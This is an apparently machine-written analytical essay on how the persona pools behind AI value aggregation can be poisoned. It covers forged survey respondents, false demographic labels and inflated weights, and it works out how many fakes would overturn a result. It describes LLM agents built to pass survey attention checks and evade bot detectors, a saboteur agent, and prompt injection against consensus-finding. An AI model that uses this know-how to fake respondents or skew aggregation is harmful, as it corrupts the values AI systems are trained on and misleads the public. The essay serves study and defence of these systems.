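# Manipulating AI value aggregation by poisoning the personas that represent constituents

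## How personas stand in for people, and where they can be tampered with

Value aggregation means combining the values or preferences of many people into a single policy, set of principles or training signal for an AI system. Its constituents are the people whose values the result should take into account. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this with real constituents in 2023 in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Members of the public chose principles for a written "constitution" to guide a model's training. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, the principles that most participants chose would govern.

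Asking real people takes time and money, and every new question means asking again. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives the time and expense as the reason language models look tempting as a substitute for public deliberation. The substitute is a persona, a profile (demographic data, survey answers, narrative text) that a language model uses to answer or argue as a constituent. The personas available to a given aggregation make up its persona pool.

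Rigging a vote requires access to the voters or the ballots, but an attacker can rig a persona system by tampering only with the records used to create the personas. Poisoning means adding, altering or removing records or personas to change the aggregate. The constituents may well not notice, because they usually have no way to see or correct the personas that represent them. *Habermolt* (2026) aims to provide one.

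### From survey record to combined result

One current design is simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), which *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* proposes for questions about what people ought to do or think. The model picks a suitable population, puts the user's question to simulated members of it, and works their judgments into its reply. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) built and tested the part that decides which individuals to ask. One of their two test sets came from a session on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. The session had 310 participants and covered the 2024 US campus protests.

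The organisers recruited those 310 participants by stratified sampling, filling a set number of places from each demographic group so that the sample resembled the US population. A participant then answered a survey by writing a few opinions and casting a series of agree/disagree votes.

The record also includes the person's gender, age, political and religious affiliation, education, household income, and whether they live in a city. These demographic labels go into the persona, and in many surveys they also determine how much the record counts. Analysts multiply each respondent's answer by a survey weight so that the sample matches the population. If young men make up 10% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each young man gets a weight of 2.

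The next stage is the persona text. Kraiczy and colleagues put the participant's profile, opinions and votes into the system prompt, the standing instruction that a language model reads before any question. They used Llama 3.1 8B with no further training. Here the persona is little more than the record itself. In other designs, a language model writes the persona from the record and adds material that no respondent supplied.

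Querying all 310 simulations for every question would be too slow for a chat reply, so the system selects between three and ten. A representative persona is one chosen in this way to speak for a whole cluster of similar records. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A small, cheap model reads each participant's context together with the question, and predicts where that person's answer would fall in a space in which nearby points stand for views the same people tend to agree with.
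2. Every participant gets a budget of one vote.
3. The algorithm draws a circle around each candidate and widens all the circles together until the people inside one of them hold *n/k* votes between them, where *n* is the size of the pool and *k* the number of places.
4. That candidate gets a place, the algorithm deducts the *n/k* votes from the people in the circle, and the widening goes on until it has filled all *k* places.

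With 310 people and ten places, a place requires 31 votes. The first step makes its prediction from the persona's text, before the persona has answered anything. Anyone who can change that text can therefore affect who gets to speak as well as what they say. Some designs build representatives instead of picking them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), for example, sorted citizens' assembly answers into five clusters per topic and turned each cluster into one persona.

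The chosen personas then produce simulated answers, which the system combines. In SAGE the result is a single written reply, though Kraiczy and colleagues leave the question of how best to write it to future work. In other systems it may be a vote count, an average or training data.

Training data has lasting effects on a model. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Language models turned each respondent's answers into short dilemmas, each with one reply that matched those answers and a plausible one that contradicted them. This produced about 500,000 training examples, or a couple of hundred per respondent. Training on one country's examples brought a model closer to that country's independently measured cultural profile, with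 up to 27.7% less error than strong baselines. Survey records can therefore change a model's values, and deleting a bad respondent's records afterwards doesn't change a model that has already trained on the examples.

### Personas with and without a person behind them

Much of a persona can come from sources other than a constituent, as an older design shows. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built a testbed of 1,586 synthetic Americans for research on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make models serve people who disagree. They sampled a handful of attributes per profile from census microdata, the anonymised answers that individuals gave to the American Community Survey, and had GPT-4 discard about 8.5% of the combinations as inconsistent. They then added a personality profile drawn from published probabilities, took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list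 they compiled by hand, and asked GPT-4 to fill in open-ended fields such as lifestyle.

The census records describe people's circumstances, while the values came from the list and from GPT-4. An attacker who wanted to shift what this simulated public cares about could edit the list without changing any census records.

The later stages also use GPT-4. It answered each question without seeing any profile, then rewrote the answer to suit a particular persona, and the dataset records the rewritten version as the one the persona prefers. When a role-playing model checked that assumption, it held 96% of the time. With 200 such pairs per persona, the dataset has 317,200 pairs. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas, and GPT-4 mostly reached substantial agreement with them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 to 0.8). That is decent evidence that models and humans read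 a profile in the same way, but the check did not test whether the profile resembles a real person, and a forged profile would pass it too.

A different approach ties each stand-in to a particular person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a digital representative by results: it should lead the group to the same collective outcome that the person it stands for would have produced. Write π\* for the behaviour of the real participants, π̃ for the same group with one or more people replaced by agents, and τ for the decision mechanism, meaning the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome ω. Each pairing of a group with a mechanism gives a distribution of outcomes, f(π, τ). The measure of misrepresentation is then

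max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)] with ω from f(π\*, τ), E[Q(ω)] with ω from f(π̃, τ) )

where Q scores outcomes by what they are worth to the participants and L measures the gap between the two expected scores. A perfect copy of someone's wording scores zero, but so does an agent that talks quite differently and never alters the expected payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues argue that copying is both too strict a standard and too loose: too strict because style may not matter, too loose because small errors can compound over several rounds of discussion.

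Jarrett and colleagues used consensus-finding as their test case. In groups of three to five, people in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers then trained agents on this data to stand in for individual participants, and found that this was feasible.

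By this definition, a tampered persona does harm to the extent that it changes the outcome. Suppose an attacker reverses one persona's vote in a group of five. If the real vote would have been three to two, the decision may flip. If it would have been five to nothing, the decision stays the same and the persona still looks like a faithful representative. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case over all mechanisms and payoffs, but an actual test can only try a few. The comparison also needs a π\*. Jarrett and colleagues have one because real people took part. The PERSONA profiles have none, so nobody can tell by this standard whether one of them is a faithful representative.

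### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute offers the broadest account of how such processes can go wrong. Baum defines manipulation as any action that alters society's aggregate values so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. This deliberately wide definition covers genocide, loaded survey questions and tactical voting, as well as teaching ethics, which Baum thinks is mostly good. Poisoning is narrower and less ambiguous, since it alters the record of what people value without changing the people themselves.

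Baum sorts manipulations by the decision they affect: standing (who counts), measurement (how the system obtains each individual's values) or aggregation (how it combines them). A hacker could affect standing by adding or removing votes, measurement by changing votes, and aggregation by changing the tabulation. The steps of a persona process fit these categories fairly well, with some overlap.

| Step | Category | What tampering changes |
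|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Standing | Who is in the sample at all |
| Survey answers | Measurement | What a constituent appears to want |
| Demographic data and weights | Standing, aggregation | Which group a record speaks for, and how heavily it counts |
| Persona text | Measurement | What the model takes the constituent to be like |
| Selection of representative personas | Aggregation, standing | Which records get a voice on a given question |
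| Simulated answers | Measurement | What the persona contributes |
| Combined result | Aggregation | How the contributions become one output |

Baum also separates design (the rules) from implementation (what happens once the rules are in place). To manipulate standing, a designer might admit only allies, while someone who can't change the rules might kill rivals. Baum lists no way to manipulate aggregation at the implementation stage, because Baum's framework counts every change in how values combine as a change of design. In persona systems, however, forged records can change which personas the selection step picks without changing the selection rule, so an auditor who reads only the rule's code will find nothing wrong. This attack could instead be classed under standing, since the forged records are extra members of society.

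Baum also worries that if AI systems ever have standing of their own, someone could mass-produce them to dominate the count, perhaps just by copying software onto new hardware, and that one attack on a mass-produced type could change the values of many subjects at once. Similar risks apply to personas. Their standing comes from the constituents they represent, but they are just as easy to copy. A whole pool also often runs on one language model, as the 310 Remesh simulations did, so tampering with that model would affect every persona in the pool.

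### Who might attack, and what for

An outside group, such as a campaign, a company or a foreign government, starts with only the access that the recruitment step gives any member of the public. In an open online survey, it can sign up, possibly many times and with software filling in the answers. To do more, it has to break in, or persuade an insider to help, which Baum counts as social engineering.

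A participant is a real constituent with a legitimate place in the sample, who controls what goes into one record, including their answers, stated age and stated party. Stating false views or attributes to get a better result is strategic misreporting, and identity checks won't catch it because the identity is genuine. Under Jarrett and colleagues' definition, a representative should reproduce the participant's behaviour, so a faithful representative of someone who misreports will misreport too.

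Data suppliers, including survey companies, hosts of public datasets and firms that sell access to simulated people, have access to many records at once. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes an attack on scientific research through public datasets. The attacker downloads a dataset, alters it to favour a conclusion, uploads it again to an open platform, and waits for AI agents working for honest scientists to find it. The PERSONA and PLURAL datasets are both public, so an attacker could try the same with either. Paid services carry a different risk. Kraiczy and colleagues describe an emerging market in which a provider runs the simulations and customers see only the answers. These customers cannot check whether a persona's profile matches the record behind it, or whether that record exists.

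Insiders have access to every step. Baum argues that authorised designers can manipulate the result without breaking any rule. Several choices about standing, measurement and aggregation are ethically defensible, so a designer can find the one that gives the desired result and defend it on principle. Even a project run without any intent to manipulate involves many such choices. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, dropped 18 of the survey's 59 groups of questions because those groups asked about personal habits or perceptions of the world instead of what people ought to do. The decision was reasonable and openly documented, and it removed almost a third of the question groups from the training signal.

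The number of records an attacker must tamper with depends on the attack's aim. Flipping one decision takes only enough records to cross a threshold, which may be very few if opinion is close to evenly split. Shifting an average takes consistent changes to many records, or to a few with heavy weights. Silencing a group can take fewer records than either. In the Remesh example, 31 people with similar views are guaranteed one of the ten places. If an attacker removes or alters one of their records, the group loses that guarantee, although it may still get a place by luck.

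The fourth aim is to discredit the process, which any visibly bad result would achieve. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) models a similar attacker, one malicious agent that is a legitimate member of a group of language-model agents and is rewarded most when the group's decision fails.

### How large is the attack?

The poisoned share is the fraction of records or personas that an attacker controls, or *m/n* for *m* poisoned records in a pool of *n*. The figure means little unless the step it applies to is known. One record is 0.3% of the Remesh pool, but if the selection step picks its persona as one of ten, it is 10% of the personas behind the reply. Weights can also raise the share. If an attacker holds 5% of the records, and each has a weight of 2 while all others have a weight of 1, the weighted share is about 9.5%.

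When a small pool stands for a large population, each forged record represents more people. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the number of people one must simulate grows only with the logarithm of the population's size, and in their example about 9,000 people stand for all 8 billion, with ten simulations per question. (They give the error tolerance as 0.03, but their formula gives about 16,000 people at that tolerance and 9,000 at 0.04.) An attacker with 90 records in a pool of 9,000 has a poisoned share of 1%, which in effect represents 80 million people. The proof assumes that the 9,000 are drawn at random from the population, so its guarantee doesn't cover a pool that contains forged records.

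### No test of the whole chain

No preprint posted since the start of 2025 appears to test persona poisoning directly, by poisoning a persona pool, running the aggregation, and measuring how much the AI system's adopted values change. Such a test may exist that was described only on a website or in the press. The case that persona poisoning would work therefore rests on evidence about the individual steps.

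Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Living constitutions*. They simulated 1,000 citizens who propose provisions for an AI constitution and a committee of 50 that votes on them. Half the seats went to citizens drawn by lot and half to developers, whom they assumed to be honest. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs passed. It stayed robust with up to 55% bad actors among the citizens when they proposed harmful provisions, up to 80% when they flooded the committee with bogus claims of disagreement, and up to 65% when they used an even mix of the two tactics.

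Those thresholds are high largely because of the developers. In the simulation, an honest member votes correctly 85% of the time and a corrupt one backs a harmful provision 95% of the time, so on average a harmful provision wins a majority once corrupt members hold about 44% of the seats. With half the seats safe, that takes about 88% of the citizens. Unlucky draws of the committee do damage earlier, which is why the reported threshold is 55%. With no safe seats, corrupting 44% of the citizens would be enough. A second experiment by Beltoft and colleagues also suggests that the developers' share of seats matters. With at least three quarters of the citizens corrupt, typical runs ended with almost only harmful provisions when developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer, and with almost none when developers held three quarters. The simulated citizens were also sets of fixed probabilities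 rather than language-model personas, and nobody trained a model on the resulting constitutions.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies personas and attacks on aggregation in separate chapters. One chapter builds digital twins of Brazilian citizens from their policy preferences. Another uses data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom and attacks consensus-finding with prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacks aim to amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. These aims are similar to those of persona poisoning, but the attacks enter through the discussion rather than the records used to build the twins.

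The individual steps have better support. *PLURAL* shows that survey records can change a model's values, although all its records were honest. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) covers the persona step. A single false belief written into an agent's stored profile influenced its behaviour across tasks, though the experiment did not combine the agents' answers into a collective result. It is unknown how much of an attack would carry over from one step to the next. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the raw survey answers, and 78.0% of the time using the examples that language models generated from them. Most of the information in an honest record seems to survive the rewriting, and there is no obvious reason why less of a forged record would survive.

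## Fabricated respondents in the survey records

The easiest way for an outsider to tamper with a persona system is to answer its survey as an invented respondent. The later steps still process the answers as a constituent's views.

### How a forged response becomes a persona

Suppose one of the 310 participants in the Remesh session had been a program with a made-up identity. Its record would have had the same fields as the others. The language model would have answered as the invented participant, whose persona could have filled one of the ten places. The training method in *PLURAL* would turn the record into a couple of hundred training examples.

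Most clues to a forgery arise while the survey is being filled in: typing rhythm, pasted text, device, location and account history. Persona builders work from answers and demographic data, which contain none of these clues. A filter like the one Castricato, Lile and colleagues used removes profiles whose attributes clash, so a coherent forgery passes. Builders can also hide some of a respondent's answers and test whether the persona predicts them, but a forged record may do better on this test than an honest one because real people contradict themselves.

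More detailed personas don't solve the problem of fabricated respondents. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds attitudes and moral views to the profiles, on the grounds that demographic traits alone often fail to capture what people think. The added detail should help a model imitate a real constituent, but it also gives a forger who fills in the whole questionnaire control over more of the persona.

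### Westwood's synthetic respondent

The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that can produce such records. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes the program's two layers. The first extracts each question and its answer options from the web page, transcribes the audio of any video and describes images in words. The second is a language model that chooses the answer. The main experiments used OpenAI's o4-mini.

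Before each survey, the program randomly draws a demographic profile (age, gender, race, education, income, state and party), with probabilities based on census estimates. The model receives this profile along with its earlier questions and answers, so that a respondent who has reported three children gives the same number ten questions later. A single prompt of about 500 words, used for every survey, tells the model to answer as the assigned person would, write at that person's level of education and show ordinary human limitations. The first layer then enters the answer, simulating reading pauses, mouse movements, and typing with mistakes and corrections.

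A fabricated respondent differs from a persona only in its purpose, since it answers as a constituent who doesn't exist. A persona system that used its answers would be building one persona from the output of another.

Westwood ran most tests 300 times, with a new profile each time. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of 20 standard attention checks, which are meant to catch careless respondents and simple bots, for a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. On tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing FORTRAN code, it declined 97.7% of the time. When asked for the state capitals, profiles with a postgraduate education got 95.5% right, and those who had not finished high school got 30.0% right. Reported rent rose with income, and 88-year-olds with children said they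 spent no time at children's sports events.

The program's imitation of human respondents was imperfect. It never endorsed two items on a scale measuring the wish to see society in chaos, whatever its profile, and its overall score on state capitals (74.8%) was too high to be typical of the general public. Models not told to feign ignorance can be much easier to spot. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, gave GPT-5 fifteen personas from different social classes, and it answered every SAT mathematics question correctly under every persona. However, its answers to questions about money, risk and careers varied with the persona. Surveys of values consist largely of such questions, so responses to them are fairly easy to fake.

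Westwood then added a short instruction telling the program to favour one party in its answers but still report its own party accurately. In a hypothetical 2028 presidential race, the Republican's share was 38.3% with no partisan instruction, 97.3% with a pro-Republican one and 1% with a pro-Democratic one. The respondents still named the party in their profiles, so anyone who checked the sample's balance of Democrats and Republicans would have seen nothing unusual.

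For the polling test, Westwood used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents, all favoring one candidate, would have changed who was ahead, depending on the poll. It would have taken 55 to 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. At about five cents per survey in model fees, 52 fake respondents would cost $2.60.

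Westwood calculated these numbers from published results and put no fake respondents into a live poll. Most of the trials ran the language model alone, without the slower layer that imitates a person at a keyboard. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the program answers questions, but provides little evidence about whether its behaviour on the page would reveal it as fake. Westwood did demonstrate the complete process on Qualtrics, a common survey platform.

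### How many fakes reverse a lead

Suppose 1,000 people choose between two policies, and 510 prefer A while 490 prefer B. A leads by 20 answers, or 2 percentage points. Each fake answer for B reduces the gap by one, so 20 produce a tie and 21 put B ahead, 511 to 510.

More generally, let *n* be the number of real respondents and *L* the lead as a fraction, here 0.02. If the attacker adds *m* fakes who all choose the trailing option, the result changes when

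*m* > *L* × *n*

Many surveys close once they have enough responses, so fakes replace real people. If *n* is now the total including fakes, the condition becomes *m* > *L* × *n* / (1 + *L*), and 20 fakes are enough on average. Whether fakes are added to real respondents or replace them, they must make up more than *L* / (1 + *L*) of the total, which is roughly *L* when the lead is small. A larger survey raises the number of fakes needed but not the share. In a pool of 310, like the Remesh one, seven added fakes would reverse a 2-point lead.

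Fake respondents that sometimes choose the other side each shift the result less. Westwood's pro-Republican respondents chose the Democrat 2.7% of the time, so it would take about 22 of them to erase a Democratic lead of 20 answers. Fakes can also change a result without political instructions. Westwood's program, when given none, chose the Democrat 56.3% of the time and the Republican 38.3%. About 112 such respondents, submitted by someone who only wanted the payment, would on average overturn a Republican lead of 20.

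Inaccurate personas don't offer much protection either. If personas misstate their respondents' views equally often for genuine and forged records, the real lead and the effect of the fakes shrink in the same proportion, and 21 fakes are still enough on average. If forged records are more consistent and their personas therefore more accurate, slightly fewer would be enough.

A pollster would call a 2-point lead among 1,000 people a statistical tie, because the margin of error on the lead is about 6 points. An aggregation rule that adopts whichever option has more support would still adopt the leading one. Westwood also simulated an average of ten polls, only five of which an attacker had corrupted. Fewer than 30 fake respondents in each corrupted sample of 1,500 turned a narrow lead into an apparent tie, and none of the five polls looked unusual.

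### Getting into the panel

The main objection is that Westwood's program never had to get into a survey. Many surveys recruit from a panel, a standing pool of registered people whom a company invites or admits to studies. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases that they think Westwood conflates: a person who gets a chatbot's help with some answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates in a managed panel without human involvement. In their view, Westwood showed only the second. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep persistent identities, track behaviour across studies, check devices and look for anomalies across the whole pool. An agent in such a panel would need a credible account history and would have to avoid triggering signals designed to reveal coordinated accounts.

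The critics disclose in their letter that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but withheld the scripts that submit them, so their complaint that the code was withheld is only partly right. The journal *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the letter in May 2026.

The objection is still a good one, and Westwood concedes part of it, noting that an attacker would have to create false accounts and then have the panel sample them. Prolific had about 102,000 active workers in the United States in 2026. If a survey drew 1,000 of them at random, an attacker would need roughly 2,100 accounts to expect 21 in the sample. Creating thousands of accounts with believable histories is much harder than answering a questionnaire.

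Panels don't always draw at random, though. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) opened a survey to Prolific workers in three countries during the British morning. 71% of the respondents were British, although the American pool is almost twice as large. When places go to whoever is online, a program that checks for new surveys around the clock has an advantage, so the attacker needs far fewer accounts.

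The attacker may not need false accounts. *Who Answered This Survey?* separates deception, where no real person stands behind an account, from delegation, where a real panel member hands the work to an agent. In Baum's terms, deception corrupts standing and delegation corrupts measurement. Persistent identities defend against deception but do little against two dozen genuine members who let the same program answer for them.

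How a survey recruits people affects its risk of fabricated respondents more than any of its questions do. Westwood thinks that open-enrolment surveys, which accept volunteers from across the web, are most at risk, while surveys that recruit through randomly chosen telephone numbers or home addresses are probably immune. A persona project that uses a randomly recruited survey has the same protection.

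### Field estimates of contamination

Early evidence of how common fake respondents are in practice was weak. Van der Stigchel and colleagues reported strange response times in data from Prolific and suggested that bots might have produced them. Chetverikov replied, in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, that unusual response times do not imply bots. The original team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but maintained that the danger was real.

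Westwood and Samuel Frederick answered the same team in early 2026 by auditing one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI. They projected that AI help in 4.4% of responses could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Rothschild and colleagues object that the audit seems to have skipped the usual steps for discouraging and filtering AI use, which would make its rate too high. They also object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish the questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. The audit measured AI assistance, so even an accurate rate would not show how many respondents were invented.

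Estimates of fully automated respondents are mostly low outside Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). But Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result without access to the tool.

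The best independent estimate is higher. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught agents without catching many humans. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41.0% on a service that recruits from Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably real people who pasted text or looked things up.

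Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that used an expanded version of Westwood's prompt. The tests detected every one that ran without human help, as well as all six agents that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey. This is strong evidence against the claim that such respondents are undetectable, at least when surveys check typing and include hidden instructions that only a machine would read.

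One agent did escape. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to earn $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money. An attacker who wants to change a policy has a different budget. Twenty-one of these agents would cost about $131 to run, plus whatever the accounts cost. The harder requirement is access to the tests, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep changing them. (The designer also made no attempt to evade reCAPTCHA, a common bot detector, so as not to violate web browsers' terms and conditions.)

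Cheaper agents leave more signs that a survey response is fabricated. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete the same survey 40 times. Three of the agents used free models on a local computer and cost only electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Written answers were the best way to tell agents from humans, and the free models' writing was the least like human writing. A persona system may remove this clue if it uses a language model to turn every record into a narrative profile, because the honest respondents' personas will then be in machine-written prose too.

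Real panel members who use chatbots are another source of contamination. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. That low share is reassuring, but most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the study did not include. In 55% of the assisted submissions, the chatbot supplied an attitude, preference or other personal response, which is the kind of information value surveys are meant to collect. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions that researchers either approved or rejected, and for all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions explicitly banning AI.

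The low averages do not show that a particular value survey is safe. The estimate for Prolific by Zhang and colleagues rests on 200 people. Reversing a 2-point lead takes 2% of respondents, or four people in that sample, and a sample this small can't rule out contamination at that level. Most people who fake responses to ordinary surveys also want the payment and have no common aim, whereas a survey that will set an AI system's policy gives people a reason to coordinate, so past rates are a poor guide to what they would do.

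### Fraud that has already happened

People invented survey respondents long before language models made it easy. Pew Research Center warns that bogus respondents cause serious data-quality problems in some polls. In a 2022 Pew experiment with an opt-in sample, which people join by choice, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Most such answers come from people clicking through for a reward. The answers do not necessarily favour any side, but a persona built from one would still argue as a young American.

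Recent academic cases involve AI-generated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes how they affected a survey about foot care. Its warning signs include near-identical email addresses, entries from outside the recruitment area and many participants claiming to belong to highly under-represented groups. Fake records from rare groups are especially useful to an attacker when survey weights make those groups count for more. In software engineering, *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) reports that suspected AI answers affected the interpretation of written responses more than the quantitative results, which should worry anyone who builds personas from written opinions.

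The clearest case of fabrication meant to influence a policy comes from a public consultation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names. If a process had counted each comment as a constituent, most of its input would have come from that campaign and that student.

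In April 2025, US federal prosecutors in New Hampshire announced the indictment of eight people connected with the market-research firms Op4G and Slice, alleging that they had billed clients about $10 million for fraudulent survey data. If the allegations are correct, the fraud came from the suppliers themselves, so a panel's checks on its members would not have protected the clients.

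## False demographic labels, survey weights and quotas

A fabricated respondent has to claim an age, a region and an ethnicity as well as an opinion. While a false opinion affects only one answer, a false demographic label affects how much every answer in the record counts and, in some systems, whether the record is included at all. An attacker who can edit the demographic fields of genuine records doesn't need to fabricate respondents. They can find people who already hold the opinion they want to promote and move them into a scarcer group, without changing any of their answers.

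### How a label becomes a weight

A group's survey weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but 20 of 1,000 respondents, or 2%. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 5, and each of the other 980 gets about 0.92.

Five false entrants join the survey and claim to belong to the group. The group then has 25 of the 1,005 respondents, so each member's weight falls to about 4. The five make up only 0.5% of the sample, but they hold a fifth of the group's 10% share, or 2% of the weighted total. If they had claimed to belong to the majority, they would have held a little under 0.5% of it.

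All the extra influence comes from the 20 genuine members, whose combined share drops from 10% to 8%. Weighting fixes the group's total, so the rest of the population loses nothing. In general, if a group has population share *P* and *g* genuine members in the sample, *m* false entrants hold

*P* × *m* / (*g* + *m*)

of the weighted total. This never exceeds *P*, however many entrants there are. To control more than 10%, the attacker has to infiltrate a second group.

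How far the result moves also depends on what the genuine members think. Reversing a 2-point lead among 1,000 people took 21 ordinary fake respondents. Six false entrants are enough if the scarce group is evenly split, and three are enough if all its genuine members back the leading option. If they all back the trailing option, false entrants achieve nothing, because they only replace votes for the same side. The best target for an attacker is therefore a group that has few members in the sample and disagrees with the attacker.

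Many surveys weight by several characteristics, and the factors can multiply. A respondent from an age group that counts double and a region that counts triple may get a weight of about six.

### One respondent in the 2016 Daybreak poll

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran the Daybreak tracking poll with a fixed panel of about 3,000 people. It showed Donald Trump ahead when most other polls did not. Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of the difference to one panellist, a 19-year-old black man in Illinois who supported Trump. *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew* (Miller, 2016) quotes Cohn as reporting that this man sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent and 300 times as much as the least-weighted one. He could improve Trump's margin by one point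 on his own, which is consistent with 30 times the average weight being 1% of the total weight in a panel of 3,000.

The pollsters did not really dispute the size of the effect. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) put it at "often less than a point" and mentioned another heavily weighted young black panellist, who supported Clinton. The weights were large because the poll matched its sample to the population on small groups, such as young minority voters, as well as on large ones.

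Nobody suggested that the man in Illinois was fake or had misstated his opinion, but the weighting formula would have given a forged record with the same labels the same influence. His effect was much larger within his own group, where he alone was enough to lift Trump's support among black voters into double digits. That matters for any persona system that reports what a particular group wants.

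Daybreak also weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, and false labels were probably common here because some people claim to have voted for the winner when they did not. If the Obama group includes people who didn't vote for him, his real voters get too little weight and the sample leans Republican. When the Los Angeles Times recalculated the results without this weight, the results generally moved by one or two points, and in three of 14 weeks a Trump lead became a Clinton lead. Which candidate led therefore sometimes depended on a self-reported label, although the recalculation doesn't measure how many panellists had misremembered or lied.

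### Trimming the weights

The usual remedy for extreme weights is trimming, which reduces any weight above a set maximum to that maximum. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) uses a maximum of 10. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which deals with consumer panels made of language models, trims a related kind of weight at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Both papers acknowledge that trimming introduces bias.

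Neither limit would have stopped the five false entrants. Their weight of 4 is well below the limit of 10. The group's 25 records make up about 2.5% of the sample, so the 99th percentile equals their own weight, and trimming there would leave it unchanged. Percentile trimming can catch a lone outlier like the man in Illinois, but it misses a small bloc of records with the same high weight.

A maximum weight of 3 would reduce the false entrants' share from 2% to about 1.5%. Without an attack, it would also cut the group's share of the total from 10% to 6.25%. If 80% of the group and 48% of everyone else support a policy, the correctly weighted result is 51.2% in favour. With the weights trimmed to 3, it is exactly 50%, so the policy loses its majority even though there was no attack.

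Arie Kapteyn, who directed the centre behind Daybreak, left the weights untrimmed for this reason, accepting noisier results in exchange for a sample that matched the population. In *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) thought this trade-off was unnecessary. He prefers multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates how opinion varies with characteristics such as sex, ethnicity, age and education, and uses this to predict the opinion of each type of person. It then averages the predictions, weighting each by that type's share of the population. The estimate for a small group depends partly on similar people outside it, so one record has less influence.

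This should also reduce the effect of a few forged records, but Gelman warns that the method still gives the wrong answer if a sample has more supporters of one side than its demographics would predict, which is what a forger would try to produce. Dean Eckles points out in a comment under Gelman's post that the method needs a separate model for each question. That makes it hard to apply to a persona pool, which must also work for questions nobody has thought of yet.

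### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

Quotas reserve places for a group instead of weighting its answers. The best research on how people can exploit quotas with false labels is about citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people discuss an issue and recommend a policy.

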